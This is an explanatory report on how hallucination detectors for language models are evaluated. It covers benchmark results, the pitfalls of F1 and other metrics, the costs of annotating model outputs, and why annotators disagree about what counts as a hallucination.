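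The rest of the fine-tuned model's drop may be due more to training than to length itself. Chen and colleagues left out the longest 16% of the training examples. About 30% of TRIVIA+ answers have sources over 5,000 characters, so the model probably trained on fewer than half of the available examples with sources that long. Long sources also made ReDeEP run out of memory on 14% to 22% of the test answers, even on a graphics card with 95 GB.

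Developers often get around such limits by splitting the source into pieces and accepting a claim if any one piece supports it. This fails when a claim combines facts from different parts of the document. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) ran Bespoke-MiniCheck, a trained 7-billion-parameter fact checker, on whole documents and on pieces of about 500 tokens. They looked at claims whose wording matched the whole document better than any single piece. On 8 of 11 datasets, splitting changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of these claims, while the opposite change stayed below 5%.

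Newer detectors can read much more text at once. Kovács and colleagues' model reads up to 32,768 tokens, which should be enough for the longest TRIVIA+ source at the usual rate of about four characters per token. The original LettuceDetect tagger reads at most 4,096 tokens, so that source would have to be cut or split.

### Detectors outside their training data

Niu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on held-out parts of the datasets they trained them on. Dubanowska and colleagues also tested detectors on a different kind of data. A logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's activations had an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth, but only 0.51 on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. SAPLMA's AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.55. Logistic regressions trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another scored only between 0.45 and 0.56.

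ReDeEP is not a trained classifier, but developers tune its settings on labelled data, and these settings also worked less well on a different dataset. Its AUROC on Dolly, a small question-answering dataset, was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

Detectors that read the text itself also lose accuracy on new data. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports that the large LettuceDetect tagger had a token-level AUROC of 0.96 on one question-answering dataset but only 0.61 and 0.69 on two others.

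The largest drop is on code. Kovács and colleagues took real fixes for software bugs, presented them as answers from a coding assistant, and inserted small errors into half of them. One answer, for example, calls an invented PyTorch function, `set_active_device`. The older LettuceDetect tagger, trained on RAGTruth, had a span F1 of 0.17 on these answers and a precision of 0.11, so nearly nine-tenths of the text it flagged was correct.

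Large judge models did hardly better, with a span F1 of at most 0.22. They often flagged correct new code as fabricated because it wasn't in the existing files, although a bug fix has to add something new. Kovács and colleagues' own model, trained on similar examples, reached 0.60. This shows the value of training data from the same field, but the same method injected the errors in both the training and test sets, so the model may do less well on mistakes that coding assistants make on their own.

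### A competition in 14 languages

Mu-SHROOM was an open competition to mark hallucinated spans in answers from 38 language models. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that 43 teams made 2,618 submissions. For each question, the organizers picked an answer that seemed to contain hallucinations or was otherwise worth annotating. At least three people then marked the words in it that Wikipedia did not support.

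The main score was intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of characters that both the system and most annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. In the ultrasound record, a detector that marked 23 of the 58 characters the annotator marked, and nothing else, would have an IoU of 0.40.

The best system for each language scored between 0.53 (Spanish) and 0.78 (Italian), with 0.65 in English. The average team scored between 0.31 and 0.51. On the hardest items the top systems did no better than chance, and even the top teams missed at least 20% of the hallucinated spans. Scores tended to be lower where the annotators disagreed more, but the correlation was weak to moderate (0.16 to 0.37).

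Evidence mattered more here than labelled examples. Teams had to find their own sources, and a submission that retrieved documents had a 70% chance of outscoring one that did not. Submissions that relied mainly on the organizers' data did worse than the rest. The organizers' tagger, which received only the answer and so could not check facts, ranked near the bottom.

### FaithBench and contested summaries

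The lowest scores come from *FaithBench*, a dataset that Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) designed to be difficult. They reasoned that annotators' time is best spent on cases that automatic detectors cannot settle. They ran five detectors, including GPT-4o as a judge, on summaries of the same passages by ten language models, and kept the passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed unsuitable passages, the final dataset had 660 summaries.

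Balanced accuracy on these summaries ranged from 45% to 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The way the summaries were selected makes low scores almost inevitable. If three of the five detectors flag a summary and two do not, then two or three of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy on that summary is 60% or 40%, whatever the annotators decide. This limit does not apply to a detector that was not used in the selection, but the same summaries will tend to be difficult for it too. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of detectors may not hold for ordinary summaries.

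The choice of labels also lowered the scores. FaithBench has two categories for borderline cases, "benign" for additions that a reader would accept and "questionable" for cases on which people may differ. The original evaluation counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as consistent. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) left out both categories and used the label that most annotators supported. With a prompt from the same source, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rose from 56.3% to 62.5%. The best judge without examples, o3-mini, reached 68.8%, and a judge that saw annotated summaries of the same article reached 84.0%.

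Tamber and colleagues ran the same detectors on three other datasets as well. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (trained) | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (trained) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
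| o3-mini as judge | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

Tamber and colleagues point out that FaithBench may be unfair to HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, because Bao and colleagues used both to select the passages. But Bespoke-MiniCheck and o3-mini were not used in the selection, and their scores fell by about as much, so the contested summaries seem to be hard for detectors in general.

Godbole and Jia's results suggest one reason. They sorted claims by how many word pairs each shared with its source. On summaries and long answers, the detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source's wording. They also tended to flag supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily. The detectors can therefore easily miss an error in a summary that copies a passage almost word for word but changes one detail.

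### Why F1 figures from different datasets are not comparable

The simplest reason is that F1 depends on how common hallucinations are in the test set. Even the F1 for flagging everything varies widely.

| Test set | Hallucinated | F1 for flagging everything | F1 of a trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth business descriptions | 64% | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 23% | 0.37 | 0.59 |
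| RAGTruth answers | 18% | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Code answers | 50% | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The RAGTruth rows all describe Niu and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-2-13B. This detector is about equally good on business descriptions and on answers to questions. Its balanced accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.81 on the descriptions and 0.83 on the answers. Its F1 is 20 points higher on the descriptions because a much larger share of them contain hallucinations.

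A detector can get a respectable F1 without being useful. On the code answers, Kovács and colleagues report an F1 of 0.67 for another MiniCheck detector with 7 billion parameters. Its recall was 1.00 and its precision was 0.50, which means it flagged practically every answer.

Papers also use "F1" for different quantities. Bao and colleagues report F1-macro, the average of the F1 for hallucinated summaries and the F1 for consistent ones. If half of the summaries were hallucinated, a detector that flagged all of them would have an ordinary F1 of 0.67 but an F1-macro of 0.33.

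Balanced accuracy avoids the first problem, but two detectors with the same score can tend toward opposite errors. Godbole and Jia compared detectors on 14 datasets of claims. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy, but its figures were nearly the reverse. On 5 of the 14 datasets, the two detectors agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

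These differences matter to anyone who uses a detector to measure how often a model hallucinates. On one set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, and a smaller MiniCheck model with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2 points.

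## How is text annotated for hallucinations, and what does it cost?

Most of the detector scores above depend on labels people made by hand for RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. In both projects, at least two people labelled each response by comparing it with its source. The projects differed in whom they hired, what the annotators marked and how they handled disagreements.

### Two annotators and a third review

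Niu and colleagues wanted RAGTruth's annotators to be able to follow an argument, notice small inconsistencies and understand news stories. They used a professional vendor to hire people with a bachelor's degree in English, communications or a related field, and paid each annotator $25 an hour.

RAGTruth also used simple material, which made annotation easier. All the questions were about daily life, and each came with only three passages. The data on each business covered eight fields, such as parking and Wi-Fi, plus up to three customer reviews. A good score on RAGTruth is therefore weak evidence that a detector can handle technical questions or messy records.

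The annotators worked in Label Studio, a program for labelling data. Each page showed one source and the six responses that different models had written from it. The annotator marked every hallucinated span and assigned it one of the four error types. A RAGTruth source is on average about 2.9 times as long as a response, so reading it once for all six responses, instead of six times, cuts the total reading by about 62%. But an annotator who misreads the source may repeat the mistake on several responses.

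Two annotators labelled each response independently. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. Responses where their annotations differed considerably received a third review.

Some labels depended on a rule about empty fields in the business data, which models often took to mean "no". For example, if the Wi-Fi field was empty and the response said that the restaurant had no Wi-Fi, the annotators marked a hallucination. They added a note to these spans so that developers with a different policy could remove them. There are 1,642 such spans. They make up 11.5% of the total but 59% of the spans marked in GPT-4's business descriptions, so a different rule would have removed most of GPT-4's recorded errors on that task.

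### Training and repeated votes

Chen and colleagues trained 18 fluent English speakers to annotate TRIVIA+. The training took two rounds, in which they audited the annotators' work and gave feedback on systematic errors. After training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, their shared label was right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the long sources made the work especially hard.

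The 89% is a little lower than it would be if annotators made mistakes independently. On a yes-or-no question, two annotators who are each right 77% of the time would both be right in 59% of cases and both wrong in 5%, so the labels they agreed on would be right 92% of the time. TRIVIA+ uses four labels, so independent mistakes would match even less often. Some examples therefore probably lead different annotators to the same mistake, which collecting more votes does little to correct.

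The annotators labelled each sentence as Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned or Supplementary (for remarks that don't bear on the question). They also highlighted the phrases in the source that justified the label. Written guidelines for difficult cases let them look up general terms on the internet, but not specific people, dates or events. One answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, while the article refers only to "Docter", so the correct label is Not Mentioned. Another answer gives a bank's stock price for August 8, 2024. The source gives the same price for "today" but is timestamped August 1, so under the guidelines the answer is Contradicted.

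For the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if fewer than three of the four votes matched, another two voted. Chen and colleagues then applied the Dawid–Skene statistical model, which estimates each annotator's error rate from their agreement with the others, and removed several weak annotators. Three annotators labelled all of the remaining two-thirds. The majority decided each sentence's label.

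### Clinicians as annotators

Some texts need annotators with professional training. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) had clinicians check summaries of hospital stays against the patients' records. The clinicians did not know which summaries came from a language model and which from the original hospital staff. The team split the summaries into 13,290 short statements, and the clinicians marked each one as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record.

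The 25 annotators were clinicians from fields such as anesthesiology, pediatrics and emergency medicine. Each labelled all the statements for 12 of the 100 patients, so every statement received three labels. They worked from searchable PDFs of the clinical notes. The three annotators each chose a different label for 478 statements. Two other clinicians then labelled those statements, and when they also disagreed, they settled the label in discussion with a third.

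The first round of labelling took 1,618 hours, or about 65 hours per clinician and 2.4 minutes per label. Each label was fairly quick because each clinician labelled about 133 statements for the same patient and could reuse what they had learned from the record. Each patient still took a clinician more than five hours. The current release, described in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains slightly fewer statements (13,070).

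The clinicians all co-authored the study, so there is no wage bill to report. Their time would have cost about $40,000 at RAGTruth's rate of $25 an hour, or about $162,000 at an assumed clinician rate of $100 an hour.

### What makes a label expensive

At 250 words a minute, an annotator would need about two minutes to read the median TRIVIA+ source and about an hour to read the longest. Searching helps when a claim is supported, because the annotator can stop at the passage that confirms it. To show that a claim has no support, the annotator may have to check the whole source, including passages worded differently from the claim.

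Finer labels require more decisions. Chung and colleagues divided the same summaries into 4,182 sentences and 9,108 single claims, so labelling by claim took more than twice as many decisions. Span labels add further work, and the lower agreement on RAGTruth's spans suggests that these labels need a third review more often.

Expert annotators cost more per hour, and their work can also be slow. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes an experiment in which physicians took around 10 minutes to rate one clinical summary. They rated nine qualities, including accuracy and organization, so the task was broader than looking for hallucinations.

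### The cost of rare hallucinations

A developer who needs a certain number of hallucinated examples has to pay for all the clean responses that annotators read along the way. If n is the number of hallucinated responses needed, r the share of responses that are hallucinated, k the number of labels per response, t the hours per label and w the hourly wage, then

cost = (n / r) × k × t × w

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 hallucinated responses. If each response gets two labels, each label takes four minutes, and annotation costs $25 an hour, labelling one response costs $3.33.

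| Share hallucinated | Responses to label | Hours of work | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,333 | 444 | about $11,000 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 2,667 | about $67,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 13,333 | about $333,000 |

The first two rates are realistic. In RAGTruth, 29.1% of answers to questions contain a hallucination across all six models, compared with 48 of 989 (about 5%) for GPT-4 alone.

The example combines the $25 wage paid by Niu and colleagues with the four minutes reported in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025). Annotators in the latter study were checking a model's reasoning about difficult, disputed examples. Ordinary short answers may take less time, and using the clinicians' 2.4 minutes would reduce the cost at a 5% rate to about $41,000. But the calculation leaves out the cost of recruitment, training and third reviews.

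Developers need the clean responses to teach a detector what not to flag and to measure false alarms in testing. But a developer with 1,000 hallucinated responses probably has little use for 19,000 clean ones.

Annotating text from weaker models yields more hallucinations for the same money. About 93% of the hallucinated answers to questions in RAGTruth come from the Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. If Niu and colleagues had annotated only GPT-4's answers, they would have had too few errors to train a detector. However, a detector trained on RAGTruth learns mainly from the mistakes of models that developers have since replaced.

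### Crowd workers and language models

Crowd workers, who do small tasks for many clients through an online platform, are cheaper than graduates hired through a vendor. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used Amazon Mechanical Turk to get three labels for each of 400 texts, each marking whether the text was consistent with its source. The 1,200 labels cost $572, including two small pilots, or about 48 cents each. Approved labels took three minutes on average, so the cost was roughly $9.50 per hour of approved work.

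That price excludes the cost of checking the labels. The workers had to explain each label briefly, and Nahum and colleagues read every submission. They rejected 1,163 of the 2,363 submissions, often because the explanation was meaningless or copied from the task, and sent the examples back for another attempt. If reviewing each submission took one minute of a $25-an-hour employee's time, the review would have cost about $985, more than the labels themselves. Even with this review, the workers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

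Nahum and colleagues estimate that labels from a language model cost 100 to 1,000 times less than labels from people, including experts. Running GPT-4 once over 640 examples cost about $4.50, or 0.7 cents per label. PaLM 2, an older Google model, cost about 15 cents for the same examples. Each run took around eight minutes. A crowd worker's label cost about 70 times as much as GPT-4's and 2,000 times as much as PaLM 2's. Both ratios fall outside the published range, so it is better treated as a rough order of magnitude. A label that takes a person four minutes at $25 an hour costs $1.67, about 240 times as much as GPT-4's.

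Developers save less if they run several models and prompts, as Nahum and colleagues did, or pay people to check the results. The price doesn't show whether the labels are accurate enough to use.

### Filtering by word overlap

If most responses contain no hallucinations, a developer can try to find those that might before paying anyone to read them. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept only questions for which the commercial model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference answer. ROUGE measures how much wording two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the resulting hallucination rate of 35%, the wages in the example above would be about $9,500.

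The filter tends to exclude errors that change only a detail. If the reference answer is "July 1–3, 1863" and the model writes "July 1–3, 1836", three of the four tokens match. That gives a score of 0.75 on the simplest version of ROUGE, so the filter excludes the answer before an annotator sees it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRIVIA+ may contain too few of these subtle hallucinations.

They also checked whether the filter had made detection easier. Their fine-tuned detector had an AUROC of 0.775 on answers with a ROUGE score below 0.01 and 0.723 on answers between 0.01 and 0.1. They consider this difference small and conclude that the filter does not favour easy cases. But both groups passed the filter, so the comparison provides no evidence about answers above 0.1, where the near-copies would be. The detector also did slightly better on the answers with the least overlap, which,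 if anything, suggests that the filter does favour easy cases.

### Extra votes only on disagreement

The voting scheme in the first part of TRIVIA+ saves money by collecting extra votes on doubtful sentences. If each annotator answers a yes-or-no question correctly 77% of the time and mistakes are independent, two votes would settle 65% of cases, four would settle another 23%, and the remaining 13% would need six. The average would be 2.96 votes per case, almost the same as giving every case three. If a coin toss decides any ties left after six votes, about 90% of the final labels would be right, compared with 87% for a majority of three.

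The gain is probably smaller in practice because annotators share some of their mistakes, and voting stops when the first two agree on a wrong label. If the 89% accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured also held during the first round, about one in nine of the labels settled by two votes was wrong, and nobody looked at them again. A third vote could not have overturned those labels, but a dissenting vote would have shown which were doubtful.

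### Human review only of disputed cases

Developers can also use models to screen every example and ask people to check only those where a model's label differs from the existing one. Seo and colleagues ran four language models on 1,749 examples from fact-checking datasets and kept those where at least one model's label differed from the original. Another model then assessed the reasoning given for each differing label, and people reviewed only the 344 examples that passed. If two annotators each spend four minutes per example, this review takes about 46 hours, compared with 233 for all 1,749.

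The annotators saw the model's reasoning and judged whether it was correct. This is quicker than annotating from scratch, but an annotator may accept a doubtful conclusion because the argument for it is fluent. Nahum and colleagues also had experts review only disputed labels, but hid both the original label and the model's answer from them.

Neither procedure can find an error that the models share with the original annotators, because nobody reviews the cases where they agree. This also inflates the measured accuracy of the models used to select cases for review. Suppose a model agrees with 800 of 1,000 original labels. Experts review the other 200 and decide the model was right on 60, so its measured accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. If 40 of the 800 undisputed labels are also wrong, its true accuracy is only 82%.

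Seo and colleagues used four models to select the examples and, to avoid this bias, left those models out of their main before-and-after ranking. But Nahum and colleagues selected cases with GPT-4 and PaLM 2 and then scored both models on the corrected labels, so some of the improvement they report for those models may come from how they chose the cases.

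## Why do annotators disagree about what is hallucinated?

Published agreement between annotators ranges from barely above chance to almost perfect. Nahum and colleagues found the lowest agreement, among crowd workers paid to decide whether texts were consistent with their sources. Two workers agreed on a text's label 60.5% of the time on average. Chance would have produced about 57% agreement, because the workers chose one of the two labels much more often than the other. Kappa was therefore 0.07. The highest agreement comes from a competition on detecting hallucinations in Arabic answers. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas of 0.94 to 0.98 between two annotators, measured separately for each of 17 language models.

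### How much the task leaves to judgement

Much of this range probably reflects how much the annotators had to work out for themselves. The Arabic annotators had a verified answer and supporting evidence for every question, so they mostly compared two short texts. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also made comparison easy by showing annotators an original text beside a version into which a language model had inserted one error. The annotators named the type of error, or rejected the edit if it was ungrammatical or harmless.

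*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) asked annotators to mark the smallest spans in Llama-2-13B's responses that would have to change to make each response faithful to its source. The study's kappas below measure only agreement on whether a response contained a hallucination, so agreement on the exact words was probably lower.

| Task | Study | Kappa |
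|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers judging consistency | Nahum and colleagues | 0.07 |
| Marking spans in news summaries | CH-Wang and colleagues | 0.39 |
| Two experts on disputed examples, working alone | Nahum and colleagues | 0.49 |
| Marking spans in dialogue replies | CH-Wang and colleagues | 0.50 |
| Marking spans in restaurant descriptions | CH-Wang and colleagues | 0.55 |
| Naming the type of an injected error | Abdaljalil and colleagues | 0.74 (Hindi) to 0.83 (English) |
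| The same two experts after discussion | Nahum and colleagues | 0.85 |
| Checking answers against a verified answer | Alansari and colleagues | 0.94 to 0.98 |

Annotators probably had similar raw agreement on summaries and restaurant descriptions, even though a list of a restaurant's attributes is much quicker to check than a news article. If they flagged responses at the rates in the final labels (28% for summaries and 54% for descriptions), these kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 75% and 78%. Most of the gap in kappa arises because hallucinations were rarer in the summaries, which makes chance agreement higher.

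RAGTruth contains similar material, but its annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83 if each annotator flagged as many responses as are flagged in the final labels. It is not clear why this kappa is so much higher than in the 2023 study. Training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CH-Wang and colleagues also ran a pilot round and revised their guidelines afterwards. Agreement on RAGTruth's spans was lower, at 78.8%, because annotators had to notice the same error and mark it in the same place.

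The two experts in the table co-wrote the paper, and the 222 disputed examples they labelled were unusually hard. On the disputed part of their own sample, the crowd workers had a kappa of −0.004. The experts disagreed on 54 of the 222 examples when working alone and on 15 after discussion. The experts' kappa of 0.85 therefore does not measure independent agreement, since one expert may have given way to the other.

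### Borderline categories

FaithBench shows how much borderline cases lower agreement. Bao and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.748 for the labels "consistent" and "unwanted" (a clear hallucination that readers would not accept). Alpha fell to 0.679 when they included benign hallucinations as consistent, and to 0.58 when they added "questionable" as a third category. Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, so inexperience does not explain this. Agreement was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round, and the annotators discussed their disagreements in a second round.

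Part of the fall in agreement comes from how the labels are defined and combined. An annotator who chooses "questionable" is predicting that other people would disagree, so two annotators agree on that label only if they both make that prediction. An annotator's label for a summary is also the worst label they gave to any of its spans. If two annotators mark the same harmless addition but one of them also doubts another phrase, their labels for the summary differ.

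The line between benign and unwanted hallucinations is also unclear. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that says water has a smell and a statement that water is odorless. The statement contradicts the passage, which fits their definition of an unwanted hallucination. But it is also common knowledge, so a reader might accept it, which would make it benign.

How reliable a model looks compared with others depends partly on which kinds of hallucination the evaluator counts. On FaithBench's difficult passages, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contain unwanted hallucinations, which ranks it fourth of ten models. If questionable and benign hallucinations also count, the share rises to 84% and the model drops to joint seventh.

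### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues relabelled examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, set aside 159 that they considered ambiguous, and sorted these by main cause. The examples below are theirs, except the linguistic one, which is invented.

| Kind | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document gives part of a person's name, and the claim gives the full name |
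| Linguistic | 29.6% | The document says "the mayor promised to reopen the bridge in May", and the claim dates the promise to May |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | One text says "United" and the other says "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document says 1000.3, and the claim says 1000 |

The remaining 2.5% fit none of these categories. The shares are approximate, because an example can be ambiguous in several ways but got only one category. The football example, for instance, is also contextual, since the reader has to infer which United the document means.

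A written rule can settle many contextual and numerical cases. For example, TRIVIA+'s guidelines treat a full name as unsupported if the article gives only the surname. Linguistic cases are harder to write rules for because each depends on its own wording. The ultrasound answer, which uses "for the best pictures" loosely, is probably a linguistic case.

When judging an answer takes background knowledge, the labels depend on who the annotators are. Bao and colleagues dropped passages about European sports because their annotators didn't know the terms. For *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 40 people corrected answers from the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM, the 14-language competition. The 15 without a computing background deleted about 25% more text as wrong than the 25 with one. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because most of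 the 15 had studied the humanities and many questions were about history or art.

Annotators often don't notice that an example is ambiguous. Seo and colleagues asked two annotators whether a model's reasoning about each example was correct and whether anything in the example was debatable. Their answers matched on only 52.4% of the 344 examples. In 106 cases, both annotators saw nothing debatable but disagreed about whether the reasoning was correct. Asking annotators to report their doubts would therefore miss many of the examples they disagree on.

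Some datasets contain much more ambiguity than others. Seo and colleagues found 14 ambiguous examples among 100 from ExpertQA and 7 among 100 from RAGTruth, but only 1 among 90 from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. The true numbers are probably higher, because people inspected only examples where a model's output differed from the label. An automatic filter had also removed about 42% of the original statements beforehand because they were too vague to verify. One of these was "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to. Splitting a response into separate claims can make statements vague even if they were clear in context.

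Strong models also disagree on the ambiguous examples. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the examples that Seo and colleagues considered clear and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. This suggests that careless annotators are not the only cause of disagreement. But the clear set consists mostly of examples on which four other models had all agreed with the original label, so agreement there would be high anyway.

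### Disputes over the rules

Annotators can read a text the same way and still disagree about what should count as a hallucination. RAGTruth's annotators flagged statements that were true but missing from the source, whereas FaithBench's could label them benign. A lawyer checking a contract summary would probably want such additions flagged, while a tourist reading about a city might welcome them.

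RAGTruth's rule that an empty field does not mean "no" is also debatable. A restaurant's owner may never have filled in the Wi-Fi field, so an empty field does not justify writing that there is no Wi-Fi. But many people reading a list of amenities would assume the restaurant lacks any that are not listed. The rule makes annotators more consistent, but their agreement is not evidence that the rule is the better interpretation of an empty field.

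The same is true of the almost perfect agreement in the Arabic competition. In HalluScore, one of its two datasets, a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty counts as an error and not as a hallucination. The guidelines for the other dataset, HalluTruthQA, count a response as hallucinated if it contains any incorrect claim, and mention no exception for uncertainty. Alansari and colleagues combined the two datasets to train detectors. A wrong answer such as "I think it was 1950, but I'm not sure" could therefore have a different label depending on the dataset, although agreement was high in both (kappa was 0.92 for HalluTruthQA's yes-or-no labels).

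In one example, a model was asked in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. Qabbani graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945, and the model answered "In the year 1945". The answer was labelled "hallucinated", presumably because the model accepted the false premise. An annotator who checked only the year would have passed the answer.

Agreement also falls as the labels become more detailed. For HalluTruthQA, kappa was 0.86 for broad types of hallucination and 0.80 for narrow ones.

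### Where a span begins and ends

Annotators who agree that a statement is wrong may still mark different words. Liu and colleagues note that some people highlight only the main noun, some the whole noun phrase and others the entire sentence. Under Mu-SHROOM's guidelines, annotators should mark the fewest characters that someone would have to edit or delete to correct the answer, but should also use their own judgement.

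Vázquez and colleagues measure agreement as the average share of annotators who marked a character, counting only characters that at least one annotator marked. On the test data, agreement ranges from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. English agreement is lower partly because more people labelled the English data. A character that only one person marks contributes 1/3 to the average if there are three annotators, but 1/12 if there are twelve, as there were for some English answers. Agreement rose when they recalculated it with fewer annotators per answer, but this did not explain the whole difference between languages.

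Liu and colleagues tested a way around the problem by having participants rewrite each answer to make it correct and counting every deleted token as marked. On average, two participants agreed on 75.6% of tokens, compared with 46.2% for the original span labels on the same 150 answers. But two people marking tokens by coin toss would agree half the time, so the 46.2% looks too low, possibly because the calculation left out text that nobody had marked. The participants could also use Google or GPT-4o, whereas the original annotators had only Wikipedia.

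Rewriting also has problems. In one example, the model wrongly named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or. The participant corrected the title and deleted the sentence about the prize, which was true of that film but irrelevant to the corrected answer. Participants also still disagreed in some cases. When a question and its answer spelled a Russian director's name with different Chinese characters, some participants changed the name and others left it alone.

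### Mistakes and legitimate differences

An annotator who overlooks a sentence in the source has made a mistake and will usually change the label after seeing it. If two annotators still disagree when both have seen the same evidence and know the rules, they have a legitimate difference of reading. Discussion can help separate mistakes from legitimate differences, but the result depends on how the researchers run the discussion.

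Nahum and colleagues' experts tried to resolve their disagreements and failed on 15 of 222 examples (7%). Seo and colleagues also reviewed disputed examples a second time, but they classed 159 of 344 (46%) as ambiguous. Both the datasets and the procedures differ. Seo and colleagues counted an example as ambiguous unless both annotators agreed on the verdict and neither saw anything debatable. A procedure that pushes annotators towards a verdict will find fewer legitimate differences than one that invites doubts.

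Researchers also disagree about what to do with the differences that remain. Many projects force a single label because a product has to decide whether to show a warning, and precision and recall both require a yes or no. A single label also removes individual annotators' mistakes, which a detector should not learn. Others argue for keeping each annotator's vote because a single label hides real uncertainty. If half of all careful readers would accept a sentence, it is misleading to label it simply as hallucinated or faithful.

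### Reducing several votes to one label

Researchers usually combine annotators' labels by majority vote. Nahum and colleagues also tried a strict rule with their three crowd workers, counting a text as inconsistent if any of them said it was. Suppose each annotator misses 30% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of clean texts, and their mistakes are independent. The strict rule would miss only 3% of hallucinations but wrongly flag 27% of clean texts. A majority vote would miss 22% and wrongly flag 3%.

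CH-Wang and colleagues labelled a token as hallucinated if at least two of three annotators had marked it. If all three find the same response faulty but each marks different tokens, no token gets two votes, and the response is labelled as having no hallucinations.

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, gives more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. For yes-or-no labels, it assumes that every response has one true label and that each annotator has one fixed rate of flagging hallucinated responses and another of flagging clean ones by mistake.

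Suppose that 30% of responses are hallucinated and three annotators vote on one of them.

| Annotator | Flags hallucinated responses | Flags clean responses | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | Hallucinated |
| B | 60% | 30% | Clean |
| C | 60% | 30% | Clean |

The majority label is "clean". The model instead compares how likely these votes are in each case:

Hallucinated: 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.043

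Clean: 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.017

The probability that the response is hallucinated is 0.043 / (0.043 + 0.017) = 0.72, so the model sides with A.

Nobody knows the annotators' rates in advance, so an algorithm has to estimate them from the votes. It can start by treating the majority labels as true and calculating each annotator's rates against them. It then uses these rates to calculate the probability that each response is hallucinated, as above, and uses the probabilities to recalculate the rates. Suppose the probabilities for all responses add up to 30, and those for the responses that B flagged add up to 18. B's new rate for hallucinated responses is then 18 / 30 = 60%. The algorithm repeats these steps until the rates and probabilities stop changing.

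### Keeping the distribution of votes

Vázquez and colleagues kept the votes in Mu-SHROOM as soft labels, which record the share of annotators who marked each character as hallucinated. Suppose one annotator marks "over 50,000 casualties", another marks only "50,000" and a third marks nothing. The soft label is 0.67 for the number and 0.33 for the words around it. A majority vote would label the number as hallucinated and the other words as clean. A detector trained on the soft labels would learn to give the number a score of about 0.67 instead of 1.

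The detectors were evaluated in two ways. The main measure, overlap with the majority label, assumes that annotators can reach a consensus. The other is the rank correlation between the detector's scores and the soft labels, which is higher when the detector gives higher scores to text that more people marked. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The winning system for Spanish had the best overlap (0.53) but a correlation of only 0.01.

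Soft labels do not separate annotators' mistakes from legitimate disagreement. With three annotators, a soft label of 0.33 may mean that a third of readers would object to the text, or that one annotator misread it. More annotators would give a better estimate of how opinion is divided, but they would cost more. The Dawid–Skene model can discount an unreliable annotator, but because it assumes one true label, it treats a reasonable minority reading as an error.

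### Mistakes that annotators share

Neither majority vote nor the Dawid–Skene model can correct a mistake that most of the annotators make. Suppose annotators A, B and C label 100 responses. All three flag 30 that contain obvious hallucinations, and nobody flags another 50. The remaining 20 say that a restaurant has no Wi-Fi when the Wi-Fi field in the source data is empty. The project's rule is to flag these, but B and C have forgotten it, so only A does. A majority vote then labels all 20 as free of hallucinations.

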